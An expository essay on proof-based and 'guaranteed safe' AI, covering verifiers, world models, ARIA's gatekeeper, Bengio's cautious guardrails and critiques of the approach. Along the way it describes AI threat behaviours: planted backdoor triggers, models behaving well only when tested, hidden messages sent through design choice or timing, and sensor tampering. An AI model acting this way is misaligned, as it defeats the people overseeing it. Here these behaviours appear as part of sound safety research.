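Two papers in 2026 made broader claims. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. But designers can prove a limit on a system without predicting everything it does, as Wilson told Loosemore in 2005.

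In June 2026, José Pascual Gumbau Mezquita of Jaume I University in Spain argued in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that nobody can build an AI that is both fully general and verifiably safe. He first considers systems that do not change, and argues that no algorithm can certify all the safe ones and none of the unsafe ones in a reasonable time. For unlimited inputs, this follows from Rice's theorem.

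Gumbau Mezquita then responds to the proposal by Melo and colleagues to restrict AI to finite machines that halt. In 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can list exactly the logical sentences that are true in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, such as a network of computers and a list of which ones are connected. Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this theorem that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite configurations of hardware.

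Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out an algorithm that can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures. People can still prove that a particular sentence is true in all of them. For example, they can prove that every finite queue with at least one person in it has a last person. A developer also doesn't need a proof for all possible hardware, because the AI will run on particular machines.

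Gumbau Mezquita allows for this. He writes that certifying safety for "any specific, fixed finite structure" is decidable, because one can search through all the cases. He adds that the search can be hopelessly long, as it would be for chess, which has about 10<sup>44</sup> positions. That is a good reason not to rely on exhaustive search, but a proof can cover many cases at once, as the range checker did.

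His main new theorem is about change. Let Φ be a rule that takes the code of any program and returns the code of its successor. He asks whether an algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe. He proves that no algorithm can, if Φ and the definition of safety meet these conditions:

- The successor's behaviour depends only on how the present program behaves, not on how its code is written.
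- A program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and so does its successor.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "this program and its successor have the same safety status". The last two conditions ensure that some but not all programs have this property.

The theorem does not apply to an AI that replaces its program only when a sound proof checker has accepted a proof that the new program is safe. The AI's next program is either proven safe or the same as its current one, so a safe program never has an unsafe successor. The rule can also break the first condition, because two programs that behave identically may lead to different proofs and so to different successors.

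Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate, which is wrong as a general claim. If "safe" means that the program answers every input with a number between 0 and 10, a checker could keep the AI's outputs in that range through a million versions that all behave differently, as long as the checker remained in place.

He partly accepts this. If designers allow only a small, fixed set of changes, he writes, the theorem "simply does not apply", although the AI loses some of its ability to improve itself. But he denies that requiring proofs also avoids the problem, because checking each new version is "subject to no general guarantee of correctness". This confuses checking a proof with finding one. A sound checker never accepts a proof of something false, but nobody can guarantee that the AI will find a proof for every good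 change, so it will have to give up some improvements. The Löbian obstacle is a separate problem, which remains if the AI has to prove that it can trust a successor that relies on the same proofs.

Gumbau Mezquita makes a stronger case against testing. If a checker examines only a finite number of an AI's responses, someone can design an AI that behaves well on exactly those and badly everywhere else. He extends this to every verifier, arguing that none can inspect infinitely many responses. But a proof checker examines an argument about the code rather than a sample of responses.

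For the same reason, proof offers a way out of a regress. He argues that if only a general AI can supervise a general AI, each supervisor will need its own supervisor, without end. A proof checker can be the supervisor instead, and it is simple enough for people to inspect themselves.

### What a designer gives up

The theorems prove that no program can correctly judge, for every program, whether that program is harmful. Better AI will not change this. The theorems leave open whether people can build a capable AI together with a proof about it, and how much generality they would have to give up.

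Anyone who insists on a proof, from the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC), that a program stops on every input must do without some functions that a computer could calculate. A machine can work through all possible ZFC proofs and list every program that takes a whole number, returns one, and has a proof that it always stops. Let D be a program that, for input n, runs the nth program on the list on n and adds 1 to the result. If all those proofs are correct, D always stops. But D differs from the nth program on input n, so no program on the list computes the same function as D.

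In practice this has no drawback. If programmers add a timer that ends the calculation after 10<sup>100</sup> steps, they can easily prove that the program stops, and nobody would wait that long for an answer. Limiting the range of outputs has almost no drawback either, because a program that already stays within the limit behaves exactly as before.

The usefulness lost by requiring proof is much harder to estimate when safety depends on what an output does in the world. Suppose an AI may act only if it can prove, in some mathematical model, that its action will hurt nobody. None of these theorems helps a designer choose that model. The AI would find no proof for most useful actions if the model were very conservative, and it could prove that a dangerous action was safe if the model left out important risks.

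## The guaranteed safe AI proposals of 2023 and 2024

Proving a program correct by hand, as the seL4 team did, took far too much work for anything as large as an AI system. By 2023 AI had begun to write programs and proofs, and several researchers proposed that it should do this work. They also wanted to go beyond proving that an AI's code obeys a rule and prove that its actions would not harm people, which required a mathematical model of the world in which it acts.

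### Code that carries its own proof

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had both written about how an AI's goals could go wrong. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they proposed a way to control a powerful AI whatever its goals are. They would let the AI write software and a proof that the software meets a specification, but not the program that checks the proof. People would then need to trust only the checker, which can be short. One checker for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, has about 300 lines of code.

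Software that comes with such a proof is called proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Its early uses were modest, such as showing that a program never confuses one type of data with another. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to extend it to everything that runs on a powerful chip, which would check each program's proof and block any program that lacked one. Secure hardware in drones, laboratory machines and factories would check each action against a formal rule before the action was carried out.

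They illustrated this with the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make its DNA and spreads it with drones. Under their scheme, the design program would release only designs that are provably safe for humans. The DNA machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety, and the data centre would not run an uncertified AI. Any one of these checks could stop the attack. But a proof that a piece of DNA is safe would need a mathematical account of what it does in the human body, which is much harder to write than a rule about data types.

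Tegmark and Omohundro divided producing proof-carrying code into four steps: discovering the necessary knowledge and methods, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. They wanted people to stay in charge of the specification and AI to help them notice what they had left out.

Writing the code is difficult because the most capable AI systems are neural networks, and nobody can read what a network has learned. Tegmark and Omohundro thought networks were too messy to verify and expected that most of the powerful verified systems would not be networks. A network would do the learning, and an AI would then rewrite what the network had learned as ordinary code. They argued that this code need not run any slower, because networks are exceptionally good at learning methods, not at carrying them out. They admitted that an AI might need human-level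 intelligence before it could turn its own knowledge into code, which some researchers would consider too late.

AI has since become as good at writing proofs as they hoped, but the leading models of 2026 are still neural networks.

Tegmark and Omohundro called their proposal the only path to AI that people can be sure of controlling. Their argument used Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reasoned that since a computer has a finite number of states, if one of its safety properties has no proof, there must be some way to violate that property, and a powerful AI may find it.

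This is correct for a finite machine, because one could in principle check every state. But the shortest proof might be about as long as the list of states, which is astronomically long for any real computer. A system can therefore be safe even if nobody can ever write out the proof, so failing to find a proof does not show that the system has a flaw. The argument is a good reason to prefer proven systems wherever a clever adversary will look for flaws, but it does not show that every other system will fail.

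Tegmark and Omohundro added that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. This is true inside a mathematical model, but a real chip can be heated, irradiated or cut open, so they wanted chips that use sensors to detect tampering and then erase their secret keys. They listed designing such hardware, and proving that it detects every physically possible attack, among the unsolved problems.

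### World model, specification and verifier

Tegmark and Stuart Russell attended the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. So did Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Montreal, and David "davidad" Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research funder. They found that their plans were similar. The following May they published a joint proposal with 13 others, including Omohundro and Sanjit Seshia. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of approaches with three components:

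- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification relative to the world model, and gives evidence that others can check.

Without a world model, a verifier can only prove facts about the AI's outputs, such as the dose it orders from a hospital pump. To prove that the dose won't hurt the patient, the verifier also needs a model of the pump and the patient.

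The model can give a set of possibilities instead of an exact prediction, and the verifier then has to show that the AI is safe in all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested modelling people this way. A model for a self-driving car could list the things a pedestrian might do without guessing which one they will do. A longer list makes the guarantee safer, but if it includes every physically possible action, the system may never find a proof that the car can drive safely.

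"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" graded each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The scale for world models runs from 0 to 5. At level 0 there is no explicit model, only assumptions hidden in the AI's training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings people can't interpret. At level 2, machine learning produces a range of cause-and-effect models, and people check whether it gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the models, and at level 4 the models have been proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model because the guarantee holds in every possible world. A proven limit on the range of a program's numerical outputs is one such guarantee, but it doesn't show that those outputs are harmless.

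The scale for specifications runs from 0, no specification, to 7, a complete account of everything people might want in any situation. At level 1 human judges rely on their intuitions, and at level 2 an AI interprets rules written in ordinary language. Engineers often work at level 3, with handwritten formal specifications of a few limited properties, such as a robot not hitting anything. Level 4 specifications are logical formulas that use neural networks to recognise things like "a person". At level 5 an AI writes the specification in pieces that people check, and at level 6 people write a comprehensive one by hand.

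Verifier levels range from 0 to 10. Levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing, from improvised trials to automatic tools that examine the AI's internal workings while searching for inputs that make it fail. Tests at levels 6 and 7 would cover every input if they ran forever. At level 8, the tester can stop after a finite time and know how much is still uncovered. A level 9 verifier proves an upper limit on the probability of failure, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that a strong guarantee needs at least level 8. They considered level 9 sufficient for a formal proof, since people only have to understand the proof checker.

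Their definition of guaranteed safe AI is looser than this, because it also allows a risk estimate that is certain to become accurate only as computation grows without limit. Such an estimate can be badly wrong when somebody relies on it, so the word "guaranteed" covers claims of very different strength.

The paper's eight examples also differ greatly in how complex a world model they need. For an AI that translates programs from one programming language to another, the model is little more than a list of permitted inputs and of what an attacker can do, and programmers can write it now. An AI that diagnoses diseases and recommends treatments would need a model of the human body and of the outside factors that make people ill, and nobody has a model of the body that could be used to prove a treatment safe.

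### The case against relying on tests

Dalrymple and colleagues accepted that tests are useful for finding faults, but denied that they could ever provide enough assurance for a very powerful AI. OpenAI had examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safety measures within a day. A model could also contain a trigger that somebody planted and that is practically impossible to find without knowing what it is.

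Even a long record of success proves less than it seems to. A self-driving car that has a serious failure once every million miles on average still has a 37% chance of covering a million miles without one, so completing such a test doesn't show that the car fails less often than that. The test results also may not hold if road conditions change, and Dalrymple and colleagues pointed out that other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to autonomous cars. A sufficiently capable AI could recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then. Yudkowsky had made much the same objection to statistical guarantees in 2013.

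They compared AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Engineers then developed a better theory, and the failure rate fell to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the use of theory, but engineers arrived at their theory by testing materials and studying collapses. A world model needs evidence of the same kind. The framework therefore moves much of the testing from the AI to the model, which is an advantage if the model is simpler than the AI or changes less often.

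### A certificate for a power grid

A small example shows how a verifier can prove a limit on risk. Suppose an AI controls a power grid that is always in one of three states: normal, stressed or blacked out. The world model gives the probabilities of what happens at each step while the AI is in control:

- A normal grid becomes stressed with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays normal.
- A stressed grid blacks out with probability 0.001 and otherwise returns to normal.

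In the model, a blackout is permanent. The specification requires that a grid that starts out normal have at most a 0.001 probability of blacking out within 100 steps.

With three states one could calculate this probability directly, but a real grid has far too many states for that. A proof certificate offers a shortcut. It gives each state a number that measures how dangerous the state is, in this case 0 for normal, 0.001 for stressed and 1 for blacked out. The checker then works out the average value of the next state:

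- From normal, it is 0.01 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.00001, a rise of 10<sup>−5</sup>.
- From stressed, it is 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.001, which is no rise.
- From blacked out, it is still 1.

The expected value therefore rises by at most 10<sup>−5</sup> per step. It starts at 0, so after 100 steps it is at most 100 × 10<sup>−5</sup> = 0.001. A blackout counts as 1 and no state counts as less than 0, so the probability of a blackout is at most the expected value, and the AI meets the specification.

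The checker needs only these three sums, even for a million steps. It makes no difference whether a person or an untrusted AI found the numbers 0, 0.001 and 1. The certificate is also fairly exact, because the true probability in this model is about 0.00098.

Now suppose that the engineers have underestimated how likely a stressed grid is to black out, and the true probability is 0.01. The proof still contains no mistake, and the checker would accept it again. But the guarantee is false, because the real probability of a blackout within 100 steps is just under 1%, nearly ten times the guaranteed limit. Checking the proof more carefully will not reveal the engineers' error, though data from real grids might.

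More cautious engineers could put a range into the model, stating only that a stressed grid blacks out with a probability between 0.001 and 0.01. The values 0, 0.01 and 1 then give a certificate that holds for the whole range, but its guarantee is ten times weaker, because it says only that the risk is at most 1%. The guarantee would still be false if the real probability were 0.05.

Dalrymple and colleagues responded to the worry that models are never perfect by showing how model error weakens a guarantee. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. For the grid, with ε = 10<sup>−4</sup> and n = 100, this is about 99%. The model then adds a risk of up to 1%, ten times the risk that the specification allows, and someone has to estimate ε without a proof. They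 also argued that every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so others can challenge them. This is an advantage, but critics soon doubted that anyone could write such a model for the cases that matter most.

### What had changed since 2005

In January 2005 Yudkowsky had divided the work on Friendly AI into four problems. The proposal of 2024 has a counterpart to each of them, and one component that he did not need:

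| Yudkowsky's problems, 2005 | Guaranteed safe AI, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Specify a class of invariants for which a proof is possible | Safety specification in a formal language |
| Design an optimizer that proves it follows its invariant | Verifier outside the AI |
| Translate a human intention into an invariant and verify the translation | People write and audit the specification, with help from AI |
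| Intend something good | Public deliberation about acceptable risks |
| (None: the proof assumes only that the chips work as designed) | World model |

Yudkowsky's proof would have covered only the AI itself, so an AI trying to cure a disease could still have chosen the wrong drug. The proofs proposed in 2024 are meant to rule out that choice. They therefore have to cover the outside world as well, which makes the guarantee far more valuable but means that a mistake about patients or power lines could falsify it, as it could not have falsified a theorem about transistors.

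The separate verifier also avoids the Löbian obstacle, because it can examine each new version of the AI without relying on the old version's judgement. The AI does not need stable goals, provided that the verifier checks everything it does before it takes effect. The designers must ensure that the AI can never remove or bypass the verifier.

The aim of these proposals was also more modest than Yudkowsky's. He wanted to give an AI a goal that humanity would endorse, whereas most of the specifications proposed in 2024 list harms that an AI must avoid during a particular task.

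### ARIA's gatekeeper

Dalrymple was already trying to put these ideas into practice at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government had set up to fund ambitious research. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) described a programme to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI operate only with a proof that the risk was acceptable. The programme had a budget of £59 million, according to Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI*, with up to £3.5 million for work on the theory in its first year.

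Dalrymple planned to use AI at almost every stage:

1. AI models of roughly human ability help scientists and engineers to write a world model and a specification in a language that people can read. People review every change, much as programmers review each other's code.
2. A training process turns a possibly superhuman AI into a controller that is easy to verify.
3. Another AI, also possibly superhuman, searches for a proof certificate showing that the controller's risk is below an agreed limit under every starting condition in the model.
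4. A proof checker, itself formally verified, examines the certificate. People put the controller to work only if it passes.

The plan mentioned many kinds of certificate, including "supermartingales", which assign numbers to states much as in the grid example. Superhuman AI would do only work that a simple program can check. AI of about human ability would help to write the world model, so people would still understand it.

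Dalrymple's example of a specification requires the probability that the AI harms anyone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing to be less than 1 in 10,000. If a storm would have cut off a hospital's power anyway, the AI isn't at fault for failing to prevent it. The rule is sensible, but applying it requires a model that predicts what would have happened without the AI, which nobody can observe afterwards.

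He also described a way to verify an AI while it runs, using a simple backup controller that can bring the system to a safe state. Before each action, the verifier must prove that the backup could still do this after the action. If the verifier fails to find a proof in time, the backup takes over at once, which is safe because the verifier proved one step earlier that the backup could still reach a safe state. The argument is an induction like the one Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, but over the AI's actions instead of its successors. The AI can be a network that nobody understands, but the backup has to be simple enough to verify, and there has to be a safe state to return to.

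The programme was to demonstrate all this in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials, where a verified system should work better and more reliably than existing methods. Dalrymple looked for fields that scientists already understand, where they can measure what they need and small errors do not quickly grow into large ones. Power grids fit these conditions fairly well, but the work of an AI that advises people on any subject does not.

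He hoped for much more in the long run. He thought companies and governments might agree to use superhuman AI only with such guarantees, if systems that had them could defend humanity against dangerous AI within 15 years and meanwhile yield more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. A simple game-theoretic model supported this, but its result depended heavily on those two numbers. AI then advanced faster than he had expected, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* announced that £18 million intended for machine learning would go to software tools instead.

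### Bengio's cautious theories

Dalrymple wanted experts to audit a world model. Bengio instead wanted an AI to learn many possible models and act cautiously because any of them might be right. He wrote in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that people cannot risk a superintelligent AI making a confident but wrong prediction about harm.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, explained the idea with a committee. Each member has a different theory of the world, and all the theories fit the evidence equally well. One of the theories is true, but nobody knows which. If the members vote on whether an action is dangerous, the one who is right may be outvoted. But if the committee adopts its members' highest estimate of the danger, it can't underestimate the danger.

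In practice some theories fit the evidence better than others. Suppose, to make up some numbers, that an AI considers three theories:

| Theory | Probability of the theory, given the evidence | Probability of harm, if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the probability of each theory, is about 2.8%, so a guardrail that used this average and blocked actions above 5% would allow the action. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed instead uses the highest estimate of harm from a shortlist of plausible theories. A theory is on the shortlist if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the likelier theories. With α = 0.1, theory C is excluded and the estimate is 1%, from theory B. With α = 0.04, theory C is included, the estimate rises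 to 50%, and the guardrail blocks the action.

Let p be the probability that the AI gave to the true theory before it saw any evidence. They proved that if α is less than δ × p, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest estimate on the shortlist is never below the true probability of harm, however long the AI runs. Unlike most statistical guarantees, this result does not require independent trials.

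It does need p to be greater than zero, so the true theory has to be among those the AI considers. The designers also have to guess how small p might be. If they want 95% confidence and think p could be as low as 0.001, α has to be less than 0.00005. A theory with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true would then be on the shortlist and could block almost anything.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if it pays out too much. The player chose an arm up to 25 times per game and learned from each result. Over 10,000 games, a very small α prevented nearly all explosions, but the guardrail rejected almost every choice and the player won little. With α close to 1, it rejected few choices and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the ordinary average, sometimes a little better and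 sometimes worse. The test therefore showed how much the player's winnings fall as the guardrail becomes more cautious, but not that the new rule balances safety and winnings better than the ordinary average in practice.

The experiment also showed how small risks add up. If a guardrail allows a 10% chance of an explosion at each choice, and the player always takes that much risk, the machine will explode in 93% of games.

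Bengio and colleagues also considered an AI that tampers with the evidence. As long as the sensors work, the theories "harm has occurred" and "the sensors have recorded harm" predict the same data, so no amount of that data can distinguish them. Yudkowsky had raised the same problem in 2005 with his green button. A cautious guardrail with a small enough α would keep both theories on its shortlist and could then block the first attempt to disable a sensor, provided that tampering counts as harm under the true theory.

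They listed six open problems, including how to calculate the probabilities with so many theories, how to avoid excessive caution, and how to assign a probability to harm described in ordinary language. In practice a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities, and an AI might learn to find actions that exploit the network's errors.

### Scientist AI in 2026

A guardrail of this kind can be no more reliable than the system that makes its predictions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed Scientist AI for this purpose, a system that would explain and predict the world without having goals of its own. People could use it for research or as a guardrail on other AI systems.

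*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gave a formal argument that the Predictor, the central part of the proposed system, would be safe. Language models learn from text that people wrote to persuade, please or deceive one another, and they may pick up those aims along with the facts. The Predictor's training data would record most text only as claims. A web page calling a drug safe would become a record that a certain author wrote this on a certain date, and the Predictor would have to judge separately whether the drug is safe. Its training would depend only on how well it explains a fixed set of data, never on what happens after people use its predictions, so it would have no reason to prefer one outcome to another.

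Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would cause serious harm even when a guardrail checks its answers. The intuition is that a disaster would require many errors in the same direction. Suppose a disaster requires the Predictor to understate the danger in 50 separate answers, and each answer has a one-in-ten chance of doing so. If the errors are independent, the probability of all 50 is 10<sup>−50</sup>. But errors in a trained network are often related, because one wrong idea can affect thousands of answers. Bengio and colleagues therefore had to assume a limit on how far training could favour dangerous Predictors by accident. They give reasons to think such Predictors are rare, but the theorem assumes this.

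The theorem covers only hidden goals that arise within the Predictor, not unintentional errors or people's misuse of correct answers. It also measures harm by what an ideal reasoner would expect from the available data, not by what actually happens. If the data support a 0.001 probability that a stressed grid blacks out, but the true probability is 0.01, a Predictor that answers 0.001 meets this standard.

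Scientist AI was still a research project in 2026. Bengio and colleagues listed the requirements for the program that would separate claims from facts, but did not provide an algorithm for it. Bengio is developing the system at LawZero, a non-profit he launched in June 2025 with $40 million from donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero needed to train and evaluate the main components at scale. The Canadian and German governments awarded LawZero CAN$300 million that September, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

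## The dispute over world models and specifications, 2024 to 2026

The proposals of 2023 and 2024 depended on a mathematical model of the world and a formal definition of harm. Critics soon argued that nobody could write either one well enough to support a guarantee, a point Goertzel and Pitt had made in 2012. Andrew Dickson made the case in a long essay on LessWrong in 2024. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had turned down an offer to co-author the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, made it in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Nora Ammann, a co-author of that paper, replied to both with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), which argued that the approach deserved serious investment but did not claim that it would certainly work.

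### Accurate but inexact models

Dickson mainly argued that a proof is about symbols, which may not match the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers formally verified software in its landing computer, but they proved nothing about the descent itself, or even that a transistor in the computer would not fail. According to one analysis Dickson cited, software faults make up only about a fifth of the risk in a Mars mission. He thought a human body would be far harder to model than a landing, and that nobody could collect the initial measurements the model would need.

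Ammann agreed that the guarantees are about a model, but argued that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, the statement "the temperature will stay below 50 degrees" can be true without giving the exact temperature. Specialists call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows everything that can happen and some things that cannot.

Suppose an AI heats a water tank that must stay below 50 degrees. The model's only assumptions are that the water warms by at most 2 degrees a minute while the heater is on and doesn't warm while it is off. A thermometer takes a reading every minute, and the heater switches off if the reading is 45 or more. After any reading below 45, the water can gain at most 2 degrees before the next one, so a tank that starts below 45 never reaches 47. The proof doesn't require knowing the exact starting temperature, the weather or the shape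 of the tank.

Like Seshia and his colleagues, Ammann wanted a monitor that checks for departures from the model and switches control to a simple backup. If the water warms by 3 degrees in a minute, the backup can turn the heater off while the water is still below 48 degrees. But if a fault warms it by 10 degrees in a minute, the water may pass 50 degrees before the monitor gets a reading it can react to.

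In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that anyone could find sound overapproximations tight enough to be useful. He liked the idea of monitoring, but thought it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. His objection to monitoring seems unfair, since the guarantee holds only if the model is correct, and the monitor checks the model. His objection to overapproximations is harder to answer, especially for models of people, which may have to allow for too many possible behaviors to support a useful guarantee.

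Ammann's best-known example is a table-tennis robot that engineers at Google DeepMind trained in a simulation, which represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. By her account, the simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most people. She conceded that nobody had a certified limit on the simulation's error. Without one, the example shows only that a crude model can be useful. Dickson had not denied this, so the example does not settle the dispute.

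Dickson also accused the advocates of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the specification can allow a small probability of harm. This is true of the 2024 paper, but Dickson's description fits Tegmark and Omohundro fairly well, because they had promised a kind of AI that people could be sure of controlling.

### Narrow fields and AI assistants

Ammann limited the approach to fields that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains. She did not think it would work for chatbots, because language is too open-ended, or for problems that depend on what individual people do. Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates talked about closed, well-understood fields when they explained why the approach was feasible, but about the dangers of advanced AI when they explained why it was important. He admitted that these were often different advocates.

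Ammann answered that the protection from many narrow systems could accumulate. If power grids, water supplies and widely used software had strong guarantees, a hostile AI or a criminal would have fewer things to attack. One reader replied that better software security would be welcome but was not really a plan for AI safety. Another pointed out that AI companies need it to stop other states from stealing their models. I think both readers are right, but about different dangers. Secure software protects people from an AI that attacks computers, and does much less against one that gives persuasive bad advice.

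Dickson expected AI to help with writing proofs, but not with writing models until it was superhuman, which would be too late. Experts had spent decades on models of physics and biology, and he doubted that adding human-level AI would transform the work. Ammann imagined AI as an assistant that suggests parts of a model and looks for surprising consequences. People would still write and audit the model, because an AI that did all the work could introduce errors or even sabotage the model.

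So far AI has improved at proofs much as both of them expected. Ammann noted in 2025 that success on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year, and AI systems now write proofs millions of lines long. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) describes the resulting division of labour, in which a person checks the short, readable statement of a theorem and a computer checks the long proof. But *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, warns that proofs are "highly sensitive to how you've formulated the theorem statement", and that checking the statement often requires experts.

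A world model is also much longer than most theorem statements, and an auditor can't find every error by reading it. If the model includes a rule that water warms by at most 2 degrees a minute, somebody has to check the rule by measuring the water.

### Specifying harm

Even a perfect model of the world would not determine which outcomes count as harm. Dickson gave the example of misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context, so a rule against false content would not cover it, and a chatbot cannot predict where somebody will post its answers. One of his readers described a program that could send a series of ordinary requests to a remote computer and happen to trigger an unknown fault in its database. It is hard to write a rule that forbids this and still lets the program use the internet.

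*Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) listed projects that could advance the approach. In the comments, Hatfield-Dodds asked, as an exercise, what a world model and a specification for a biology laboratory would look like if they had to block unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who works on preventing engineered pandemics.

Ammann replied that nobody has to define harm in general. Engineers can list the states that a particular system must avoid, or prove only that a simple backup could still bring the system to safety. AI can help by finding cases that the specification allows but people would not. Because the specification is written down, outsiders can also criticise it. The approach works well where people agree on what to avoid, such as a blackout, but less well for a laboratory, where the same experiment may lead to a vaccine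 or a weapon.

A specification can also be so strict that the AI finds no action that satisfies it. In the online discussion of the 2024 paper, a defender of the approach conceded that its most likely failure was an AI that does nothing. The defender still thought people could specify some valuable tasks without this happening, such as having robots install solar panels without hurting animals or damaging buildings, and talk to people only from a fixed script.

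The script is there because an AI could do harm by influencing people, possibly even through technical answers. Suppose a million bridge designs all meet the specification. By choosing one, the AI can send a hidden message of about 20 bits, since 2<sup>20</sup> is roughly a million. To limit this, Ammann required a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

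Engineers could make the answer unique by asking for the cheapest design, with a rule for breaking ties. The AI would then have to prove that no cheaper design exists, which is usually much harder than proving that a bridge will stand. Ammann was willing to accept a limit on the number of bits instead. One reader pointed out that an AI could also send a message by varying how long it takes to answer. Another asked what share of economically valuable work people could do under such restrictions, and nobody offered a figure.

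### Screening DNA orders

The most concrete argument was about machines that make DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro had wanted these machines to run only with a proof of safety. Dickson objected that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus does to a person is to simulate the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022 researchers had simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds said in his talk that the proposal required "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

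Ammann answered that a guarantee does not require predicting the illness. One could show that a virus cannot infect people by comparing every protein it makes with every protein on the surface of human cells and finding no pair that would let it in. This requires a model of a tiny patch of cell membrane instead of a whole body. This cautious test would also block some useful gene therapies, since they have to enter cells too.

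The argument has the right form, because a virus that cannot get into human cells cannot infect them. But it covers only one kind of harm and leaves out others, such as toxins and crop diseases. The proof would also need a reliable limit on the protein model's error. Ammann conceded that the whole plan was too hard for current methods.

Experiments could show whether she or Dickson is closer to the truth. Researchers could stop changing the model and then test it on proteins that laboratories have studied but the modellers have not seen. One confirmed case of a protein entering cells after the model had ruled this out would show that the model is unsound. Passing the tests would be weaker evidence. If the model passed 3,000 randomly chosen tests, researchers could be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 0.1% of similar cases, but someone trying to get past it would not choose proteins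 at random. Researchers would also need to run the model on ordinary DNA orders, because a model that blocks most harmless orders would be of little use even if it never missed a virus.

In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro defended a different plan, in which a biosafety board would draw up a list of approved DNA sequences and the machine would make nothing else. He denied that he and Tegmark had wanted an automatic system to decide which DNA is safe. His plan is much narrower than the one in their 2023 paper, in which the design program was to release only designs that were provably safe for humans. It is also much easier to verify, because the machine only has to compare an order with the list. But researchers often need sequences that nobody has made before, which would not be on the list.

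SecureDNA, a real screening system, uses a list of hazards instead. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes how SecureDNA divides each order into short pieces and looks for exact matches with pieces of known hazards and their predicted variants. Cryptography hides the orders from the people who run the database, and the list of hazards from the customers. Laboratories with permission to work on a hazard can get an exemption, which is a practical answer to Hatfield-Dodds's question about Esvelt, who helped design SecureDNA.

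Baum and colleagues tried the system on 67 million letters of DNA that companies had made for customers. It would have refused about 0.4% of the genes, all closely related to a listed hazard. The trial measured false alarms, not how many dangerous sequences would get through. Accepting an order means only that it matches nothing on the list.

SecureDNA also shows how a correct proof can miss a fault in a finished system. Cryptographers had proved the security of its underlying mathematical scheme. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) then examined the protocols in the software and found that one, meant to let both sides confirm each other's identity, worked in only one direction. Under some conditions, an attacker could have evaded the query limits that help to keep the list secret. Sherman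 and colleagues designed and formally verified a repair, which SecureDNA adopted.

### A proof about a lock

Baum and colleagues accept that software cannot stop the owner of a DNA machine from bypassing the screening unless the hardware enforces it. Dickson raised the same problem for every physical device. He asked how anyone can know, even if a proof about a machine is correct, that "the machine described by the proof is *this* machine". The factory may have made a mistake or added a hidden circuit. People who use an AI over the internet cannot inspect the machine at all.

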